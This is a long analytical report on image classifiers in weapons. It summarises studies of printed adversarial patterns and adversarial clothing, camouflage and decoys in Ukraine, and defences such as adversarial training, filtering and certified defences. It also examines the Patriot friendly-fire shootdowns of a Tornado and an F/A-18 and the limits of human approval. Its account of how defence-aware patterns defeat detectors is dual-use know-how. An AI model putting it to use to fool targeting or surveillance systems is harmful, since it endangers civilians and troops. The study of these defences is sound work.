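A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured this with printed patterns designed to make an image model give an object one particular wrong label. They designed each pattern from a single view, stuck it on one of seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took photographs from many positions, about 300 per object. The patterns worked in 45 per cent of the photographs overall, but the rate varied enormously:

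| Distance | Less than 15° from head-on | 15–45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 metres | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 metres | 25% | 20% | No figure |

Success mostly falls as distance and angle increase. The 67 per cent result is an exception, but there were only seven objects, so it may reflect which of them Yuan and Zhang photographed from that position.

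Even these distances, which are very short for a weapon, are relevant because what matters is how many pixels the pattern covers. A three-metre pattern on a truck 90 metres away covers as many pixels as a ten-centimetre pattern at three metres. The angles apply more directly, because a drone that circles and then dives sees the truck's roof and sides from constantly changing directions.

Yuan and Zhang also tested a common research shortcut, pasting the pattern into existing pictures with software. In the group under one metre and beyond 45 degrees, this method predicted a 60 per cent success rate, but the real prints succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time. Success rates from purely digital tests can therefore be far too high. Their own method, which rebuilds the whole scene in 3D, came much closer to the real results overall but also overestimated success beyond three metres. They used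 it to test patterns meant to hide road signs in 28 driving scenes, and found that a pattern could work from one side of the approach and fail from the other, and that two detectors failed in different positions.

The seven-object experiment tested patterns optimised from only one view. An opponent who optimises for all viewing directions should do better, as the clothing experiment below suggests.

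If a drone fires after a single detection, a pattern meant to hide a truck must fool the classifier in almost every frame of the approach, while one meant to create a false target needs to fool it only once. Requiring a long run of matching detections before firing makes it easier to hide the truck but harder to fake a target.

### Stripes and plastic sheets

Armies in Ukraine are already trying to confuse image models with much cruder methods. In 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted with bold zebra stripes, while Ukrainian drones were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Two specialists told RFE/RL that the paint could work because such trucks look unlike those in the training images. An opponent can create this kind of distribution shift without knowing anything about the model.

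One of the specialists, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, expects any particular design to work only briefly, because engineers would retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, the Russians would change the stripes, and the cycle would repeat. A truck with a swirling black-and-white design has already appeared. Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence-technology initiative, said it was adapting to new camouflage but gave no details. No one has published a measurement of the stripes' effect.

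As with the tanks under metal sheds, retraining a model to recognise military trucks in any paint pattern can lead it to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, the other specialist, notes that a model trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military. The Russian paint may therefore endanger civilian drivers even if it fails to protect the trucks.

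People also use concealment to protect civilian objects. In Zaporizhzhia, where the Russian drone apparently selected propane tanks at a petrol station, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around such tanks to confuse image recognition, Tom's Hardware reports. The city also has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, a physical barrier that should work regardless of how the model classifies objects.

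It is not known whether the sheeting works. Tom's Hardware gives no test result and no case in which a drone skipped a covered tank. In an experiment by van Woerden and colleagues, thin streaks reduced a model's accuracy far more than broad bars covering about the same area, which suggests that the shape of the covering matters. But their model recognised military vehicles in photographs, and the streaks were digital. If the Ukrainians recovered a working copy of the drone's model, they could run it on pictures of tanks with and without sheeting and compare the scores. Even a good result would hold only until Russia changed the model. A drone that no longer recognises the tanks may also target something else nearby.

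### Optimised patterns or cheap decoys

Wang and colleagues call a single printed patch a "cheap and persistent" way to corrupt a system that relies on aerial images. The threat deserves to be taken seriously because a pattern takes expertise to design but costs little to reprint. If thousands of drones carry the same model, an opponent who captures one can study the model used by all of them. A pattern in camouflage colours may also attract little attention from people, unlike zebra stripes.

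Optimised patterns may be less practical than decoys or covers, because the opponent needs the current model or a close substitute, and the pattern must survive mud, changing angles and the next software update. An inflatable tank has none of these requirements, and it may also fool the operator who checks the drone's choice. A net or a metal shed over a tank hides it from both the classifier and the operator. There seems to be no public evidence that any army has used an optimised pattern in combat, although an army that had one would want to keep it secret, and outsiders might mistake it for ordinary camouflage.

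For the drones now in use, the second view is more convincing. A good decoy is more useful than a pattern that only disrupts software, because most strikes still involve people who look at the picture. Patterns could become more useful if more drones choose targets without a person watching and keep the same unencrypted model for months. Even then, decoys would remain useful, because a defence against patterns doesn't help a classifier reject an object that really does look like a tank.

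### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model while they train it. For each training image, software searches for the allowed change that causes the largest error. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it chooses the parameters *w* that minimise the average over all training images of

max over allowed δ of L(F_w(*x* + δ), *y*)

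where *y* is the correct label and L measures how wrong the output is. Every training step contains a search of its own, which makes the process slow.

The training protects best against the kinds of changes that the engineers allowed in it. They often let every pixel change by a tiny amount, such as 4 steps on a scale of 255. A printed pattern changes fewer pixels by much more, so the training may not protect against it.

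Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on normal images, and Wang and colleagues cite losses of up to 20 per cent. They tried it on their own small set of aerial images and found it so unstable that they left the results out. The loss can be much smaller with plenty of data, and one adversarially trained person detector scored about 96 out of 100 on ordinary photographs.

### Input filtering

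Input filtering cleans the image before the model processes it. Some filters compress the image to remove fine detail, and others blur or black out suspicious areas. In tests by Wang and colleagues, compression worked well against random patches but not against printed patterns designed to be smooth. In a sample image, a leading method for finding patches found only one of the two present, and the model still missed the car whose patch the filter had covered.

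Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) combined a filter with adversarial training in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Their filter separates coarse from fine detail, blurs any area where either is unusually strong, and passes the result to an adversarially trained person detector. They tested the combination digitally against attackers who knew the whole system. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding people and penalises false detections. Against patterns on T-shirts, adversarial training alone scored 9.6 and the combination 62.0. Across four kinds of printable attack, the combination averaged 68.7, compared with 47.0 for the best earlier filter with the same detector.

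The combination did worst, at 54.6, against clothing in camouflage colours, whose weaker contrast gives the filter less to detect. The physical test used only existing videos of clothes that were not designed to defeat the combination.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an opponent who keeps the contrast low enough to get past the filter can make only small changes to the pixels, which the adversarial training should handle. But they prove only the converse, that small pixel changes produce low contrast. A flat grey sheet has almost no contrast within it, yet placing it over a truck can change every pixel of the truck by a large amount. The low-contrast pattern they tried failed against the combined system, which had an average precision of 92.7. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a better low-contrast pattern.

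### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change of a certain kind can alter the model's answer. In one approach, software cuts an image into pieces, a small model labels each piece separately, and the most common label wins. Suppose the model labels 17 of 25 pieces "truck" and the other eight "car". If a patch can touch at most four pieces, it can switch at most four votes, and "truck" still wins by 13 to 12. That holds for every possible patch of that size. With an original vote of 16 to 9, the same patch could reverse the result, so the system can't certify that image.

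The guarantee depends on the size of the patch, and an opponent who paints the whole truck can alter every piece of the image that shows it. Wang and colleagues note that few certified defences exist for software that finds objects in a larger scene, and that one of them fails if there are several patches or a large one. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and combines the model's answers. It can need thousands of runs for each frame. At 1,000 runs per frame and 30 frames per second, a drone's computer would have to run the model 30,000 times a second.

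A valid certificate guarantees only that a patch won't change the classifier's answer. If the classifier already mistakes a tractor for a tank, the certificate applies to that answer too. It doesn't cover decoys, because a decoy isn't a patch on something else.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can do very well in tests only because nobody tried to get around it. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much worse it can do when someone tries. The researchers printed patterned shirts and trousers, dressed two actors in them, and filmed the actors turning in a circle. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no box with a score above 0.5 that matched the person. The table gives the attack's success rates against one detector with no defence and with four of the nine defences tested.

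| Defence | Clothes designed against the undefended detector | Clothes designed against the adversarially trained detector | Clothes designed against three versions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Limiting unusually strong features | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| Weakening sharp edges | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Finding and removing patches | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

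Clothes designed with adversarial training in mind raised the success rate against that defence from 5.5 to 76.6 per cent, so a buyer who saw only the first column would wrongly think that it had nearly solved the problem. The clothes in the last column, designed against the undefended detector and two defended versions, beat each of the nine defences at least 64.8 per cent of the time. The software for finding and removing patches did not change any of the results, perhaps because the pattern covered the whole body.

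The experiment involved only two people, both young and tall, filmed mostly from about four metres away. The clothes worked less well from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. They also worked less well at greater distances against most of the defences. Even if the clothes succeeded 96 per cent of the time, the detector would still find the person in about one frame in 25, which is enough to trigger a weapon that fires after a single detection.

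An opponent may learn about a defence from a captured weapon, a published paper or trial and error. Engineers should therefore assume that the opponent knows the defence, and test it against several attacks, because the most obvious one may not be the strongest. When Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on a detector without adversarial training, an attack calculated directly through the filter left the average precision at 71.7. An attack that kept the pattern's contrast below the filter's cut-off left it at 58.8. If they had tried only the first attack, they would have overestimated the filter. Such a test can show only how well a defence did against the strongest attack tried.

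### A printed patch on a car roof

Wang and colleagues developed ARMOR, a defence for places where engineers have only a few hundred labelled aerial images. They first train the detector normally, then black out everything outside the boxes that mark cars and put patches of random pixels on the cars, so the detector has to recognise a car from what remains visible. Finally, they add the original images back in.

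The physical test used a printed adversarial patch stuck to the roof of a real car and filmed from above. A separate test used three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving a real car fast enough to cause motion blur would have been dangerous in such a small space. The figures are the detector's average confidence that the car is there, and the usual cut-off for a detection is 0.5.

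| Detector | No patch | Printed patch | Motion blur, no patch | Motion blur, printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Extra training on local images | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The patch left the undefended detector almost unable to detect the real car, and ARMOR restored most of the lost confidence. Extra training on local images also helped, but average confidence remained below the cut-off.

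With motion blur and no patch, ARMOR did much worse than the other two detectors. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relies more on the car itself, which looks different when blurred, and the training pictures had no motion blur. A weapon that targets moving vehicles would have this problem constantly. The weapon's threshold may also be higher than 0.5. If it were 0.8, ARMOR's average would fall below it in three of the four tests.

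The printed patches came from an attacker who didn't know about ARMOR. Wang and colleagues tested defence-aware patches only digitally. The first reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.62, and the strongest of several variations reduced it to 0.48, just below the usual cut-off. ARMOR was still a clear improvement on the other defences in the study, which had fallen to between 0.14 and 0.30 against defence-aware patches.

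### Why false alarms get less attention

Guo and colleagues list separate measures for objects that an attack makes disappear and for false detections that it adds. Most of the experiments above focus on attacks that hide a real target or cause it to be misidentified. The clothing test counted frames in which the detector missed a person, and ARMOR's main measure was confidence in cars that were present. Yuan and Zhang came closest to testing the opposite problem, in which a harmless object is mistaken for a target. They made a model give harmless objects a label of their choice, but the objects were road signs and household items.

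Part of the reason is probably that much of the research concerns surveillance cameras, which someone may want to walk past unseen, and self-driving cars, which must not miss a pedestrian or a stop sign. Hiding is also easier to score, because the tester knows that there is a person in the picture and checks whether the detector's box around them disappears. To measure induced false alarms, the tester has to decide which harmless objects an opponent would use, what label they should receive, and how many scenes without any targets to include.

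The omission matters for a weapon because a defence against hiding can cause false alarms. When Wang and colleagues trained their model with blacked-out backgrounds and without the final stage, it resisted adversarial patches well but produced many false detections. These lowered its average precision on normal images from 1.00 to 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the final stage restored it to 1.00. Measuring the model's confidence in real cars would not have revealed the fault, because the false detections were elsewhere in the picture.

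Even a small increase in the false-positive rate could be serious. In the town with 5 tanks among 5,000 vehicles, a defence that raised the rate from 5 to 6 per cent would add about 50 wrongly labelled vehicles, ten times the number of real tanks. An opponent who made buses look like tanks could add more. Testers could put adversarial patterns on buses and count how many the model labels as tanks, but nobody appears to have published such a test for a classifier in a weapon now in service.

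## Second sensors, interlocks and the human veto

A bus with an adversarial pattern on its roof may get a high score for "tank" from a drone's image model. The drone may also need a matching heat image, a position inside a map boundary and an operator's consent before it attacks. Each of these requirements can stop the attack even though the label is wrong.

### What each barrier can stop

| Barrier | Error it can stop | Error that gets past it |
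|---|---|---|
| Second type of sensor | A decoy or look-alike that fools only one sensor | An object that resembles a target to both |
| IFF | A hostile label on a friendly aircraft | The same label when the aircraft's transponder is silent |
| Area limit | Any attack outside the planned area | A wrong label inside it, or a navigation error |
| Time limit | An attack long after the situation has changed | A change before the time runs out |
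| Delayed arming | An explosion too close to the crew that fired | An explosion at the wrong target |
| Abort link | An error that somebody notices after launch | An error that nobody notices, or a jammed link |
| Human approval | An error visible to someone with time and other information | An error that the person shares with the machine |

An inflatable tank may fool a camera, but a thermal camera can show that it has no warm engine. However, if each sensor recognises 90 per cent of real tanks and their misses are independent, a system that requires both to agree will recognise only 81 per cent. A drone crew may accept that loss, but a battery defending a city from missiles can't, so its designers might use a second sensor only as a veto. The battery would fire at anything its radar labelled a missile unless the second sensor clearly showed an aircraft.

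Area limits reduce the number of objects the classifier can get wrong, though they don't make it more accurate. In the earlier example of the town, confining the drone to a depot with 100 vehicles would cut the number mislabelled as tanks from about 250 to about five. The Defense Science Board recommended a related measure, safe return corridors, in which batteries hold fire on aircraft that follow an agreed route. However, an enemy who learns the route can use it too.

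Consent and veto differ most when the radio link fails. Jamming the link stops a weapon that needs consent from attacking, but it also blocks the veto that would stop a weapon set to attack by default. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes a semi-automatic Patriot mode that needs consent and an automatic mode that allows only a veto. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but only if someone notices the mistake in the seconds before impact.

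### Numerical limits for fuzes

The US military sets numerical limits for accidental arming and accidental functioning (setting off the warhead). The limits below come from *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older revision of the American fuze safety standard. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a presentation from the US Army's fuze division, gives the same figures and lists the standard's 2017 revision among its references.

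| Phase | Unintended arming | Unintended functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence starts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves a launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before it reaches a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Nobody could fire enough fuzes to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million, so engineers rely heavily on calculation. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of failures that could arm the fuze, and give each failure a probability. Since the Second World War, designers have used two safety features that respond to different physical conditions, such as the acceleration of launch and the spin of a shell in flight. If each feature fails once in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million.

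Redington describes a shortcut in which fuze engineers assume that a software-controlled trigger fails 100 per cent of the time, then check whether the remaining safety features still meet the limit. This means that they don't have to analyse complicated code, and that the fuze's safety doesn't depend on the code being right.

These limits apply only until the munition is a safe distance from the people who fired it. Beyond that distance, the main protection for everyone near the target may be the software trigger, which the fuze engineers assumed would always fail. Directive 3000.09 does not quantify the acceptable level of unintended engagements, and no public American standard appears to set a maximum rate at which a weapon's classifier may label other objects as targets.

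The difference arises because engineers can list the drops, vibrations and temperatures that a fuze must survive, while a classifier's error rate depends on the objects in view and the weather. Any limit would have to name those conditions, for example "no more than one bus in 10,000 labelled as a tank, in daylight, from these angles". Such a limit would be harder to write than a fuze standard and would cover less, but a buyer could reject a weapon that exceeded it. Fuze review boards also insist on knowing exactly how a device works, which is difficult to explain for a learned model with millions of parameters.

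### When two checks fail together

Redington ends by warning that safety depends on the quality of the assumptions in the analysis. For separate barriers, the most important assumption is that they are independent.

Let *p* be the probability that a check fails, and suppose that two checks have the same *p*. If they are independent, both fail with probability *p*². If they always fail together, both fail with probability *p*. The correlation ρ measures where a real pair lies between these extremes, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for checks that always fail together:

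P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the probability that the pair fails is 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about a hundred times what it would be if the failures were independent.

| Correlation | Both checks fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

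Dividing the formula by *p* gives the probability that one check fails when the other already has, *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). Even with a correlation of only 0.1, that probability is about one in ten here.

Weather alone can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose a drone has a camera and a thermal imager, and 1 per cent of its encounters take place in thick dust. In dust, each sensor's check fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. In clear air, neither fails. Each check then fails once in 1,000 encounters overall (0.01 × 0.1), and both fail together once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). A unit that flew only in thick dust would see both fail once in 100 encounters. With a third check of the same kind, all three would fail together once in 100,000 encounters overall, compared with once in a billion if their failures were fully independent.

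Training data can also make two sensors fail together. If engineers collected the camera and thermal images at a single exercise, both models may learn the same shortcut, such as recognizing the muddy field around every tank instead of the tank itself. A decoy can also fool several sensors at once if its builder adds a heater for the thermal camera and a metal reflector for the radar. An opponent who knows which checks a weapon uses will try to make them fail together, so their errors may be more correlated in combat than in trials without an opponent.

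When failures are correlated, improving each check helps less than making the checks more different. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, halving both failure rates only about halves the rate at which both checks fail together. Cutting ρ to 0.01 reduces that joint rate ninefold, even if each check fails as often as before.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in British records), the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado at 17,938 feet, starting its descent to Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq. The battery sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence. Its missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

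The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, describes how several barriers failed that night. The hand-written classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and an ordinary descent towards an airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the known threat from Iraq.

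A working IFF reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted reply, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and there was evidence that the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The aircrew had procedures for flying without IFF but no way of knowing that they needed to use them.

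The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes, which the board believed made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the codes would not have helped, since both modes would have failed from the same cause. The missing reply was one of the criteria for the "anti-radiation missile" label, and it also seemed to confirm that label when the crew queried the track, so the same evidence was counted twice.

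A call to headquarters might have corrected the mistake, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board considered that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado was also following the published height and speed for its return, which had been set without taking account of the Patriot batteries' positions and missile range.

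The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide, and the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited for its flight path to change. Hawley, in his 2007 review for the Army, puts the time at under ten seconds. Neither the Ministry nor Hawley explains the difference, and they may have measured from different moments. The difference affects how much anyone could have expected of the crew, because they would have had time in a minute to ask the neighbouring battery whether it saw a missile, but barely time in ten seconds to read the screen.

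### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders added their own interlock. They kept the Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley describes the aim as a "second look" before the system engaged.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. The command centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front line also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which relays a summary from US Central Command, the agreement made all three groups of operators "increasingly confident" that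 the missile was real. The shot that followed killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of the jets.

The confidence would have made sense if the reports had been independent. Suppose each battery mistakes something harmless for a missile once in 1,000 times. A matching report from an independent battery would multiply the odds of a real missile by about 1,000. If the batteries' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the second battery repeats the first one's error about one time in ten, so its report multiplies the odds by only about 10. If the same cause always misleads both batteries, the second report adds nothing.

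There probably was such a cause. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. According to Hawley's later account, electromagnetic interference with the radar had produced a false track that corresponded to no aircraft or missile. As the interceptor approached the missile's supposed position, it switched on its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and hit it.

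The two accounts also disagree about the order. Central Command says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, while Hawley says the tactical director there said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The tactical director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. If Hawley is right, commanders had built an interlock that could be released by what looked like a routine preparation, and nobody knowingly decided to fire.

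An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Where investigators placed the cause

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded that a transponder failure on the British aircraft led the Patriot to misidentify the jet. The investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF board agreed that the transponder had failed and that the crew had followed their rules, but it treated the failure as one of eight contributory factors, which also included the American classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The head of RAF Strike Command asked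 the British side to add an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

When the Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign, it put the poor performance of Mode 4 first among the shortfalls, followed by weak links between air-defence systems and an operating method that was too automatic for the war. The weak links could also endanger the Patriot batteries. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

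Hawley looks back to decisions that designers and trainers made years earlier. According to him, an engineer at the main contractor said the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot used that logic at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. In his 2007 review, Hawley calls the underlying fault "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it.

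McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), argues that interactions can cause serious accidents even when no individual part has failed. It also argues that risk calculations often go wrong because they treat the events that start an accident as independent. Its requirements include a backup way to identify aircraft and enough control for the operator to end an engagement.

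These explanations are mostly compatible, because a working transponder, tighter criteria or a short delay could each have saved the Tornado. But a better transponder only helps when a real aircraft would otherwise fail to answer a query. It would do nothing about a false track, which has no transponder. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is correct, only tighter criteria or a delay would address both losses.

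The Army had warnings about both the labels and IFF. Hawley's 2007 review says operational tests before 2003 had shown that the Patriot's software misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the findings did not reach operator training. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Defense Science Board says Mode 4 had also performed badly in many training exercises, and that the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. Hawley had warned of the dangers of automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper, after hearing of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War.

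After the investigations, Hawley's team still saw too many simulated friendly-fire engagements in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, along with dropped tracks and lost network connections. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### IFF failures after 2003

A missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If 1 per cent of the coalition's 41,000 sorties had flown with a silent transponder, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, compared with nine ballistic missiles. A reply is much stronger evidence that an aircraft is friendly than silence is that it is hostile, so a sensible rule can treat a reply as a reason to hold fire without treating silence as permission to shoot.

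IFF was reportedly a problem again on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. *Navy's Shocking Mistake*, from the partisan outlet Conservative Free Press, lists IFF and a system for sharing friendly positions among the degraded equipment, and says the crew mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The case is therefore evidence that an automatic identification safeguard failed, but not that a classifier gave a wrong label.

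### Automation bias

Automation bias is a person's unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendation. Hawley's 2007 review describes how it leads operators to stop monitoring the system closely and to accept its recommendations without looking for contrary evidence. A reviewer who approves 19 out of 20 wrong labels prevents only 5 per cent of the wrong engagements, even though a person has formally approved every shot.

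The bias can develop because the software performs well. An operator who sees the software give the right answer for months has little reason to check the next one, and checking takes effort. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a screen for a rare event. When the event comes, someone who has been monitoring the system takes longer to notice the problem and work out what to do than someone who has been controlling it.

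The Army made this worse by putting inexperienced people in key positions and relying on what an Army board called "rote drills" to train them. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them. In his experience, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He doubts that a legal requirement for "positive human control" achieved much, because in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

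Better training is only part of the remedy. Human approval works as a separate check only if the person knows something the classifier doesn't. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw the software's symbol and the same missing IFF reply, and had no clear view of the surrounding airspace. Even an alert operator had little basis for disagreeing with the software, and so would have tended to make the same errors. A flight schedule, a voice link to air controllers or a radar in another location would have made the approval more independent.

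After 2003 the Army changed its training so that operators learned to question the Patriot's labels. It also tested a battalion-level fire coordination centre, which was to take over firing decisions from two people in a van. Hawley welcomed these changes but wrote in 2017 that the training was still too short and that operators moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

### Approval during a missile attack

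More oversight takes time, and a missile attack may leave very little. Suppose a radar detects a ballistic missile 60 seconds before impact. The software needs 5 seconds to form and classify the track, the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the missile, and the interception must happen at least 10 seconds before impact so that debris falls short. The operator then has 60 − 5 − 20 − 10 = 25 seconds to decide.

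That may be enough for one missile. If each review takes 10 seconds and ten missiles arrive together, a single operator can review two in time. A system that needs consent will then let the other eight through without firing, while a system that fires unless somebody objects will engage them without review. This is why Hawley, a critic of the Patriot, accepts that defending against large salvos requires a high degree of automation.

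The comparison can be made explicit. Let *F* be the number of wrong engagements without the extra approval and *v* the share of them that it would prevent. Let *M* be the number of real missiles and *u* the share that get through because of the delay. With the costs C_FP for a wrong shot and C_FN for a missed missile, approval is worthwhile if

*F* × *v* × C_FP > *M* × *u* × C_FN

American Patriot batteries made two wrong engagements and nine correct ones in 2003. Suppose an extra approval step would have prevented both wrong ones, and letting a missile through is ten times as bad as shooting at a friendly aircraft. The step is then worthwhile only if the delay lets through less than about 2 per cent of the missiles (2 / (9 × 10)). With 90 missiles and the same two wrong engagements, the limit falls to about 0.2 per cent, or one missile in 450. If the two errors are equally bad, both limits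 are ten times higher.

These figures overstate the value of the approval step because they assume it catches every mistake. The crew that shot down the Tornado reviewed the track and approved it. If review rarely succeeds, adding another reviewer who sees the same screen adds delay and prevents almost no mistakes.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force chose the strictest form of approval. It took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required permission from its own controllers for each engagement. Hawley argues that this effectively removed the Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission. No further missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

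Too little trust in software can also be dangerous. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management Aids* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) is a Naval Postgraduate School report on software that advises air-defence crews. It lists operators' distrust among the hazards in a ballistic missile attack. An operator who double-checks every correct warning may run out of time.

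A more selective rule would let the system engage ballistic missiles automatically but require consent for anything that could be an aircraft. The Patriot of 2003 was poorly suited to this because its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could intervene. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control over major actions and expected future wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, which a selective rule would handle better than a single setting. Such a rule would probably have required a person's consent for the shot at the Tornado, since anti-radiation missiles and aircraft can have similar flight profiles. But the software labelled the false track near Karbala a ballistic missile, so a rule based on those labels would have let the system engage it without consent.

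## What happens after a wrong decision to fire

A wrong decision to fire can kill civilians or friendly troops, or waste a munition on a decoy. Missed threats also do harm and may be common. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

One error can also lead to later failures. Suppose an air-defence battery has 16 interceptors and fires two at each missile, so it can engage eight missiles before reloading. If it fires six interceptors at three false tracks and eight real missiles then arrive, three get through, even though the classifier labels all eight correctly. A false negative can do just as much harm later. If the classifier misses a missile that destroys the battery's radar, the battery can't detect any of the missiles that follow.

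A faulty weapon can do damage without attacking anything. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares an autonomous weapon that stops responding to commands to a minefield, a point it credits to the UN researcher John Borrie. Friendly troops have to stay away from the weapon, and it may cover a much wider area than mines do.

### Why a wrong engagement is hard to stop

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, separates the probability of a failure from what he calls damage potential, the harm a weapon can do before a person stops it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the type of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how many munitions it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene.

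He compares four radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same seeker and software. If that software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, the consequences differ greatly from one weapon to another.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Likely extent of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Operator fires at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, in a small area |
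| Harpy | Weapon searches a wide area | Over 2.5 hours | One wrong target for each Harpy launched |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Operator approves each radar | Many hours | One wrong target, then the operator can stop |
| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | Drone searches a wide area | 8 to 24 hours | One wrong target for each missile it carries |

An operator who learns of an error can stop launching Harpy drones but may be unable to recall those already in the air. Suppose a unit launches 100 faulty drones an hour, and each attacks the wrong object after two hours of flight. The unit learns of the first wrong attack one hour after it happens. By then 100 drones have attacked and another 200 are flying. The error causes 100 wrong attacks if the unit can recall the drones still flying, or 300 if it can't.

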